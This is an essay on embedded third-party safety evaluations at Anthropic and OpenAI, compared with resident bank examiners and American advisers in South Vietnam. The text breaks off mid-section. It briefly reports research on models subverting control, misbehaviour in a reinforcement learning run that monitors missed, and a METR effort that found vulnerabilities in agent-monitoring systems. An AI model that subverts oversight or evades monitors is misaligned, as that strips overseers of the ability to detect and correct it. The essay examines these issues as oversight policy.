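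Much also depends on how broadly Anthropic reads these categories when it redacts. The material it removed in November concerned what was speeding up its research. On an ordinary reading, little of that would be customer data or legal advice, and only some of it would be architecture. If the embedded team wrote the same report and Anthropic read the categories narrowly, much more of the evidence should survive. If Anthropic read them more broadly, METR could say publicly that it considered a redaction unjustified, provided it did not reveal the redacted material. In November METR could describe the effect of the redactions, but the new terms also let it object to them. An objection could embarrass Anthropic into relenting, though Anthropic can still refuse.

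Nobody can yet tell how well this works. On 23 November, METR's *Updates* page listed no assessment by the embedded team. But the page is incomplete, since it omits the acceleration assessment, and a team that started in October may need more time.

### Other evaluators, and who chooses them

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

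SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after a published pilot review of the previous one. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish its opinion of the chapter, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A gradual approach is reasonable for a new partner, but a veto is awkward on this subject. According to rud.is, Anthropic had disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, went unnoticed for 11 months, and had then retroactively worsened one of its ratings for these weapons.

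Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in talks with Hugging Face. The planned work with Faculty includes testing models' abilities, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. Critics object to Accenture's commercial ties with Anthropic. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding. A large consultancy could meet both conditions and still want the developer's goodwill for other business. Commercial ties do not make Faculty's engineers incompetent or dishonest, but Anthropic and Accenture should publish what those ties are worth so that readers can consider them when judging Faculty's findings.

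METR is in a stronger financial position. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and, as in the Hugging Face inquiry, it takes no payment for its assessments beyond free use of companies' models. But it still needs a company's invitation to carry out a review. Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. METR has shown that a chosen reviewer can publish an unwelcome finding, but a company that dislikes the result can invite another reviewer next time.

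### Can six people cover a laboratory?

Critics also object that six people can't watch a whole company. Suppose that a developer has 3,000 employees, and that each evaluator has four hour-long conversations a week in addition to reading and testing. The team would need

3,000 ÷ (6 × 4) = 125 weeks

to meet everybody once, by which time most of what the first people said would be out of date. During the 11 weeks of the acceleration project, METR held only about 15 interviews.

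A small team doesn't need to meet everybody. In March, one METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Six people with access to internal documents could investigate several such questions in depth each year. They could also search for a decision without waiting for someone to mention it, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do at OpenAI.

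But the team's six members have to choose their questions, and they can choose well only if they hear about problems early enough. If they publish nothing about a launch, it may have been safe, or all six may have been busy with something else. METR could reduce this uncertainty by regularly publishing a list of the subjects its team has and hasn't examined. A list that general should seldom require Anthropic to redact anything.

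## OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026, the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI said that outside groups could assess its models during training as well as before launch. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise.

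### Four assessments

Apollo Research and METR had already evaluated OpenAI's models before release. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. The table combines the assessors' statements with OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote at length. A dash means that none of these accounts gives that term. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model partway through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success.

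| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert the means of aligning and controlling them, and would anyone notice? | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did the company's tests and monitors miss? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What goes wrong inside models during training, and how can OpenAI fix it? |
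| Team size | Six | – | – (OpenAI approves each member) | – |
| Length | Four months | – | Six weeks | – |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
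| Contact with staff | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Based at OpenAI; no further terms given |
| Right to publish | Two reports, subject to redactions and the attestation rule | – | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's question breaks down into four claims that Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argued every developer should be able to make: training gave the model no incentive to subvert control, strong tests don't provoke it to do so, the model never attempted it during internal use, and people would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Evidence could disprove each claim, so they avoid the vagueness that Cotra complained about.

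METR may set its own priorities within the run that OpenAI selected. But it had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". They have provisionally agreed on a second assessment covering OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire's work is harder to classify as oversight. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. thezvi also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Helping OpenAI fix its models may do more for safety than another critical report, but it gives the public little independent information about the company.

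The programme gives outsiders valuable technical access. Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning, including rewards and any available reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Some of this access falls within the highest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurances about frontier models, told critics that the company was sharing "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

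The assessors still have less access than an employee. An OpenAI researcher can follow a problem from one model to the next for years, but Apollo's team has four months and may examine only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The biggest differences are in whom the assessors can talk to and which messages they can read.

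### The approved-staff list and the missing messages

OpenAI selects which employees may have substantive conversations with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation continues. Under these terms, an engineer OpenAI hasn't selected can't raise a concern with Apollo privately.

A list has ordinary uses. It spares busy staff from repeated interviews, directs assessors to people who know the subject, and reduces the chance that someone reveals a secret by accident. But it also lets OpenAI determine which accounts of an event the assessor hears. Suppose that 100 people worked on a training run, three of them know that a test was skipped, and OpenAI puts 20 of the 100 on the list. If it drew the names at random, the chance that at least one of the three would be on it is

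1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98) ≈ 49%.

OpenAI chooses which names to list. It might list the people who know most, which would improve the odds, or team leaders who never heard about the test. Even with a helpful list, Apollo would still have to ask about the test.

OpenAI employees' Slack messages could fill some of these gaps, but none of the assessors can read them, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. With access, an assessor could search for a test's name and find the argument about whether to run it and who objected. OpenAI has good reason not to open every channel, since messages may contain personal matters, legal advice or the secrets of unrelated projects. It could give assessors access to only the channels about the model they are assessing.

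The two restrictions make each other worse. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. This helps if Apollo already knows that a particular engineer objected to a launch. Without access to Slack, Apollo may never learn the engineer's name, and the engineer can't contact Apollo confidentially.

### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

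Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a sabotage test on one checkpoint because the team's computers were busy. OpenAI's staff then used that checkpoint for three weeks. The omission matters because Apollo has to report whether strong tests provoke subversion.

If OpenAI attests to the omission, Apollo can publish it and state less confidence in the model. OpenAI may still ask for confidential details to be redacted, such as how the test works. It may also attest to less than the engineer said. If it confirms only that nobody ran the test, Apollo can report the gap in testing but not the decision behind it.

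If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can look through the test results it has received. If, for example, the plan for that checkpoint lists 12 tests and Apollo confirms from the testing logs that only 11 took place, it has established the omission itself and no longer needs the attestation. If Apollo can't see the plan or the logs, it can report that OpenAI declined to attest to something about the checkpoint's testing, and that Apollo therefore can't tell whether the testing was complete. It probably can't be much more specific, because naming the skipped test would publish the engineer's remark.

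Now suppose no record exists, because the team never put the test in a written plan and two people agreed in conversation to drop it. If the checkpoint is within its scope, Apollo could run the test itself to see how the model would have performed, but the result would not prove that OpenAI had used the model untested for three weeks. OpenAI might in good faith decline to attest, because it has nothing to check the engineer's story against. Her word would then be the only evidence, and Apollo could not publish it. The attestation rule therefore limits what Apollo can publish much more when only a person could have revealed a fact than when documents would have revealed it anyway.

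The rule has fair arguments behind it. Employees misremember and pass on rumours, and some will talk more freely if they know a casual remark won't appear in a report. A formal statement is also better evidence than a remark because the company has to answer for it, as with the assurances OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5. But the rule lets the company under assessment decide whether an employee's uncorroborated account can appear in the report at all.

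OpenAI can also infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. If only three people on the approved list worked on the checkpoint, OpenAI can guess who it was. Employees who remember the dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang may decide not to mention the test. California sued OpenAI at about the time of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", so OpenAI's lawyers may not want the company to sign a statement about a skipped test, even a harmless one.

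For this reason readers can't treat every refusal as an admission. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that OpenAI skipped a given test, and that it would always refuse to discuss a test it had skipped. If it also refuses 10% of the time when it did run the test, the chance that a refusal conceals a skipped test is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If it refuses half the time when it did run the test, the figure falls to

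0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%.

The more often OpenAI refuses attestations for innocent or bureaucratic reasons, the less readers can infer from each refusal. Apollo could help readers by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined, even if it can't describe them.

### Describing the limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses "meta-transparency" to mean Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo's two reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and what difference those decisions made. METR and Redwood Research had less freedom in an earlier assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system.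 According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the assessors could not independently disclose any redactions.

This right makes it much harder for OpenAI to present a narrow assessment as a general endorsement. If Apollo examines one model and finds nothing, it can say that it examined only one. OpenAI also has a reason to grant sensible requests, because a refusal may be published.

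But when an assessor explains that evidence is missing, readers still don't have the evidence, as readers of METR's November report on Anthropic found. An assessor also can't describe a limit it doesn't know about. If nobody on the approved list mentions the skipped test, Apollo's report will contain no refused attestation and no complaint, so it will look the same as a report on a model that OpenAI tested fully.

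Under its terms with OpenAI, Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests catch deception in the released models but miss it in the internal one, its public report will cover only the released models. Yet *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argued that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise during internal use, often long before release. Because the restriction is disclosed, readers will know that Transluce's report omits these models, but they won't know whether the omitted results were alarming.

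The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will at least receive the unredacted report. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is an improvement on 2023, when OpenAI's directors depended mostly on managers for information about safety. The committee could ask about the internal model when the public would not know to ask. That would help only if its members read the report closely and were willing to press the company.

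### Was the pledge kept?

The three dismissed researchers all considered the programme a retreat from Altman's public commitment to continued, employee-like access. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and scope. Because Altman had already made that commitment, Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits* reports Korbak's objection that OpenAI was treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Korbak, Balesni and Wang argued that the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to keep things hidden.

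They have a grievance against the company, but people without one made similar criticisms. Von Arx said the scopes were "very narrow" and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, who help outsiders find their blind spots. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", though he considered the collaborations themselves reasonable. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of the investigation and gave each assessor different terms.

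Another criticism, from thezvi, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo will study whether models subvert control, and Transluce will study whether the company's tests are any good. Neither will check whether managers waited for those tests before a launch, or whether they waived a safeguard the company had promised. Even if all four assessors confirmed that the models behave well, the public would still not know whether OpenAI keeps its commitments. The planned follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 comes closest to checking this, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence release decisions.

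OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and to share what it learns with the industry. It lets assessors request employees who are not on the list, and it has a process for giving assessors formal statements about things they learn informally.

The reply is reasonable on details such as how long a pilot should last or which laptop an assessor should use, but it does not explain why OpenAI fell so far short of a standard Altman had set. OpenAI could have followed the example of Anthropic, which had announced a month earlier that METR's six embedded evaluators had access much like its own staff's. When OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, it did not mention Altman's pledge, as thezvi pointed out. OpenAI may well have met the accord's terms. It has not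 yet given anybody employee-like access, although it could still do so in a later phase.

### One part of one model's training

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about what they had agreed. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already judged the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers warned that the assessment might end without a clear answer.

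Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that the company called Meinke's complaint a mischaracterisation. According to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an OpenAI employee who goes by "roon" replied that the part in question was the complete training run of a frontier model. If so, Apollo has a great deal to study, but the run could only partly answer its four questions. It might show whether training rewarded subversion in that model, but not whether the model attempted subversion during later internal use. OpenAI's announcement had promised Apollo access to more than one selected model for the first stage alone.

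The right to describe limits had some practical value in this dispute, because Apollo could complain while there was still time to change the terms. Under a simple confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned about the narrower scope only from the final report, or not at all. OpenAI could settle much of the factual disagreement by publishing the agreed list of models, training stages and dates, which need not reveal how it trains the models.

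Transluce's assessment was due to start in early December, so its results are unlikely before mid-January 2027. Apollo did not give a start date when it announced its four-month pilot. If OpenAI widens the scope halfway through, Apollo will need more time or have to examine the additional models in the remaining weeks.

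## Resident examiners in American banks

In early 2012 about 65 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, then the largest bank in the United States. They could demand its records and question its staff under oath. Yet a few traders in London lost about $6.2 billion on positions that the examiners barely knew about. Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to resident bank examiners, who have far stronger legal powers than the team does and a mixed record. Examiners have failed because a bank kept them ignorant, because they deferred to the bank, and because they were slow to act on what they knew.

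### Powers and secrecy

Large American banks have two main federal supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the groups that own them, mostly through its regional Reserve Banks. Examiners visit small banks periodically. For larger banks, OCC (2008) described teams of resident examiners, each of whom worked full-time on one bank. The OCC still keeps examiners continuously on site at the largest banks, according to its *Bank Supervision and Examination*.

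ICBA's *OCC* (2023), from a trade association of small banks, reports that 63.8% of the OCC's 3,509 employees were examiners and that 31% of those examiners covered large banks. That comes to

3,509 × 0.638 × 0.31 ≈ 694 people.

Even so, the teams are small relative to the banks they oversee. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, or 4,000 for each OCC examiner on site. A developer with 3,000 staff would have only 500 for each of METR's six evaluators.

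The law makes up for some of this. Under the National Bank Act, examiners may investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. The bank cannot restrict them to agreed topics or approved employees. It can show its regulator confidential advice from its lawyers without losing the right to withhold that advice from everyone else, which removes a common reason for refusing to share it. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison, and making a false entry in a bank's books to deceive examiners carries up to 30.

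If examiners find a weakness, they usually begin with a written criticism called a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's board has to address. The agencies can then fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its managers, none of which an AI evaluator can do.

Almost everything examiners find is secret. Neither they nor the bank may publish examination reports, ratings or written criticisms without the agency's permission. Regulators do publish their final enforcement orders, but most problems never lead to one. The main reason for secrecy is that a public warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and so cause the failure it warned about. Bankers may also speak more freely in private. As a result of this secrecy, outsiders cannot tell whether the examiners are doing their job until a bank fails or somebody leaks information.

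### Missing information at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. One of its portfolios traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The portfolio grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Its positions became so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind many of them the "London Whale".

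In March 2013, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the bank had not told the OCC about the portfolio's growth and had left the portfolio's results out of routine reports while the losses mounted. The OCC did not notice the omission. When examiners asked for information, the bank gave them general assurances and figures that combined the portfolio with others. In a separate episode, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, stopped the investment bank's daily profit-and-loss reports to the OCC because he thought the agency was getting too much information. The bank later resumed them.

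The traders also hid losses from their own bank by valuing their positions at unusually favourable prices, so even an examiner with every official report would have seen false numbers. JPMorgan eventually cut its reported first-quarter earnings to correct about $660 million of the hidden losses.

The bank's measure of risk became misleading too. Value-at-risk, or VaR, estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the 95% level it is the amount V for which

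P(daily loss > V) = 5%.

In January 2012 the office's trading pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days in a row. Managers temporarily raised the limit, then adopted a new model that cut the office's VaR overnight from $132 million to $66 million without the traders selling anything.

JPMorgan's own inquiry later found a spreadsheet error in the new model. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet produced 10/210, or 4.8%, when the correct figure was 10/105, or 9.5%. Since the sum is twice the average, the error halved every measured movement and made the portfolio look much less volatile than it was.

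The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The OCC knew about the breaches and the new model but did not investigate the trades or question why VaR had fallen so far. In 2010 it had examined the office and criticised the lack of documentation for investment decisions. Ina Drew, who ran the office, objected strongly and said senior management already understood what was going on. The OCC asked for better records but did not check that it got them.

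Experts from across the Federal Reserve System recommended a full examination of the unit in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried one out, according to a report cited by National Review.

JPMorgan admitted mistakes but said its senior managers had acted in good faith and never meant to mislead. In September 2013 it agreed to pay about $920 million to American and British regulators. Prosecutors charged two former traders with hiding losses, then dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer considered their main witness reliable. The long prison sentences the law allows may therefore deter less than they appear to.

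The bank is mostly to blame for what the examiners didn't know, but they could have discovered much more by using powers they already had. With a list of the figures due each month, like the register in the 200-document example, the OCC would have seen what was missing. It could have noticed the limit breaches without any investigation.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture does not require bribery. The legal scholar James Kwak (2014) described "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, respect their status or belong to the same social networks. Resident examiners are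 obvious candidates for cultural capture because they may see more of the bank's staff than of their own agency's.

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed, and let him question anyone. His 27-page report from 2009 described managers who sought consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that little of the criticism survived, according to a ProPublica account republished by Common Dreams (2014). Examiners feared making mistakes or contradicting superiors. Some officials used their control over access to information to protect the banks.

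One supervisor told Beim that he had seen capture "set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Beim put the remark in a footnote and refused when senior officers asked him to remove it, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), another reprint of the ProPublica story. One remark does not show how common capture was, but the request to delete it supports Beim's point about how the institution handled criticism.

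Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, seemed to be the kind of examiner Beim wanted, one who would speak up. The New York Fed hired her in 2011 and placed her at Goldman Sachs, then dismissed her after seven months, according to ProPublica. While there, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life made public in September 2014.

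Many of the recordings concern a deal in which Goldman would temporarily hold shares belonging to Santander, a Spanish bank, for a fee. The deal helped Santander meet a European capital requirement. This American Life's *The Secret Recordings of Carmen Segarra* recounts that the Fed's senior official at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and said before a meeting with Goldman that he wanted to send it a strong message. But at the meeting the examiners asked their questions gently. Afterwards a colleague suggested reassuring Goldman that their curiosity was not criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing similar deals.

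These examiners knew about the deal and could question the people who had arranged it. They still worried about losing the bank's cooperation, even though the law required it. Wijk and colleagues, who had no legal right to return, admitted a similar concern about discouraging AI developers from inviting outsiders. Examiners have a practical reason to be tactful, because a bank can obey every request and volunteer nothing. But tact becomes deference when an examiner softens a conclusion to keep the conversation friendly.

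Segarra said the New York Fed dismissed her because she would not withdraw a finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. According to PBS, the New York Fed replied that it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and not because she had raised concerns about any institution. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she had sued under, and did not rule on whether the dismissal was retaliation.

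The recordings are better evidence of how examiners spoke than of why she lost her job. They cover only one employee's meetings at one bank, and the Santander deal was legal, so the Fed may have had little it could properly demand. The opening statement at the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-570*, held after the recordings came out, cited reports from former employees and suggested that the New York Fed had returned to business as usual. William Dudley, its president, told the senators that a supervisor was less like a police officer on patrol than a fire warden, who makes sure the building is unlikely to burn. A fire warden can be strict, but the comparison suggests how the New York Fed's leaders thought examiners should treat a bank that had broken no law.

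### Delay at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups, and its assets tripled to more than $200 billion between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits were above the government's insurance limit, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

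SVB's examiners had foreseen much of this. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they issued three more about its board, risk management and internal audit. In August they lowered its ratings and began preparing a formal agreement requiring it to improve, but they had not finished the agreement when SVB failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

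The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own performance seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed. It blamed SVB's managers and directors first, but also said supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did identify. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, who led the review, wrote that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

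SVB also made its risk look smaller. When its internal model showed that rising interest rates could hurt it badly, managers changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits at the bank longer. The reported risk fell, but the bank held the same bonds, much as JPMorgan had kept its positions when it changed its VaR model. Examiners had noted weaknesses in SVB's handling of interest-rate risk as early as 2020. They planned to lower its rating for that risk after an examination in late 2022, but the bank failed before they finalized the downgrade.

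Barr attributed some of the slowness to a change in the Fed's policy after 2018. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by bankregblog, calls this one of the review's most interesting conclusions and one of its most nebulous. Staff described pressure to reduce burdens on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, but there was no written order to go easy on SVB. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, complained that the review had relied on a few unattributed interviews and called for an independent review.

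A self-assessment deserves some suspicion, particularly when its author wants stronger rules. But the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also concluded in April 2023 that regulators had found problems at SVB and failed to escalate them in time. Both reviews found that SVB's examiners knew enough to act. More documents or interviews would therefore have helped little without a deadline and a penalty for missing it.

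### Rotation and joint reviews

Regulators have tried to make examiners less dependent on a single bank. In 2013 the OCC invited supervisors from countries including Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its work. The reviewers advised the OCC to move its resident examiners out of the biggest banks, according to American Banker. Compliance Week reports that the OCC then planned to station fewer people at those banks and to reassign some of its best specialists to reviews of a single risk across the industry. The agency had about 620 examiners in its large-bank programme at the time.

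The OCC also began moving examiners between banks more often. Thomas Curry, who headed the agency, said this would give each examination "a fresh and broader perspective", as quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *OCC to Loosen the Oversight Leash on Big Banks* (2014). The Federal Reserve set up joint teams from several Reserve Banks to compare the largest firms with one another. An examiner who sees six banks handle the same risk can more easily spot the one that handles it badly, and has less reason to believe its managers when they say everyone does it that way.

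Some evidence suggests that different examiners reach different conclusions about the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule determined which supervisor came next, the study could compare how each treated the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors. Banks in states with relatively lenient supervisors failed more often. The study found no sign that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The banks were mostly smaller ones. Because the examiners worked for different agencies, the result supports using a second team more directly than rotating staff within one agency.

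Supervisors also lose knowledge when examiners rotate. In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reported that the New York Fed had lost much of its knowledge of JPMorgan's investment office through a reorganisation and staff departures in 2011, shortly before the losses there. When SVB outgrew its original supervisory team, another took over and did not issue its first full set of ratings until August 2022. A bank that wants to hide something may prefer a new examiner who does not yet know enough to notice a missing report. Staggering rotations so that one experienced examiner always stays would reduce this loss of knowledge, and a visiting team could challenge the residents without replacing them.

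There is no clean test of these reforms at the largest banks, because there are few such banks and they became subject to many other new rules after the crisis. The OCC still keeps examiners on site, so it evidently did not think that distance alone would solve the problem.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in 2025 and changed its priorities. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), a memo to supervisory staff that the Fed released in November, directs examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not let procedures and documentation distract them (Fortune, 2025). Bowman said the Fed was "sharpening" its focus, not narrowing it (Federal Reserve, 2025).

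Guynn and Williams replaced the memo in April with *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026). Under the new version, supervisors should identify significant threats as early as possible and direct firms to deal with them promptly. But it sets stricter standards for issuing written criticisms and enforcement actions, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed Issues Updated Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

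Bowman has a reasonable argument in the case of SVB, whose examiners wrote many findings about governance and planning while the bank's bonds lost value. A shorter list headed by interest-rate risk might have made everyone act sooner. But at JPMorgan, the OCC's 2010 complaint about undocumented investment decisions would have looked like paperwork, because the portfolio had not yet lost billions. If examiners need proof of a material financial risk before they can criticise a bank in writing, they may have to wait until the harm is close.

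The Fed is also losing supervisory staff. Banking Dive reports that Bowman planned to cut its supervision and regulation division by 30%, from about 500 people to 350, by the end of 2026, mainly through departures and voluntary redundancy. This division is in Washington, but most Fed examiners work for the Reserve Banks, so the number of examiners inside banks will not necessarily fall by the same proportion.

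Evidence from the 1980s suggests that lenders take more risks when supervision is reduced. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied a regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender. When the office moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983, most of its supervisory staff stayed behind, and examinations in the region became much rarer for a time. The region's lenders then took more risks than similar lenders elsewhere and failed more often. The loss of staff was more abrupt than the Fed's planned reduction, and the savings and loan industry was unusually fragile, but the examiners had evidently been preventing some of this risk-taking.

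### What examiners can do and AI evaluators cannot

METR and Apollo Research have no comparable legal powers. They cannot enter a developer's offices uninvited, force it to hand over a document, or question an employee under oath. They also cannot fine the developer, order it to delay a launch, or remove a manager who misled them. A developer can end their access by declining to renew an agreement, whereas a bank that wants to stop OCC examinations has to give up its national charter, and even then it gets another supervisor.

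Examiners also have a more secure income than METR, which relies on donations. The banks pay for the examiners, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold them because it dislikes a finding. These fees supplied 95% of the OCC's revenue in 2023, according to ICBA.

Unlike bank examiners, AI evaluators can publish their criticism. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's risk report, and Apollo complained about the scope of its work at OpenAI in the middle of the pilot. An OCC examiner who publicly contradicted JPMorgan's account of its risks could lose her job and face prosecution. Developers' redaction rights limit what evaluators can publish, and an AI company can ignore a critical report, while a bank cannot ignore an order. But customers, journalists and legislators can read the criticism while there is still time to respond, whereas SVB's depositors learned about the bank's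 31 unresolved findings only after it had failed.

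## American advisers in South Vietnam

American advisers in South Vietnam had none of a bank examiner's legal powers, although their government was paying for much of the war. The United States took over the training of the South Vietnamese army in 1955 and kept military advisers there until 1973. During that time the South Vietnamese government fought a communist insurgency, the Viet Cong, and increasingly the regular army of North Vietnam. The advisers' job was to help, but they were also Washington's best means of finding out whether its ally could fight and govern.

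### The adviser and his counterpart

Each adviser worked alongside a South Vietnamese officer or official, called his counterpart. Some advisers served with army units and others with province and district chiefs. An adviser could recommend an attack or object to a theft, but he could not order his counterpart to do anything. Advisers also relied on their counterparts for news, because many advisers spoke no Vietnamese and did not see the instructions from Saigon.

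This gave the adviser reasons to report favourably. If he quarrelled with his counterpart, the counterpart might tell him less. If he reported that a unit was no better after a year of his advice, his superiors might question the advice.

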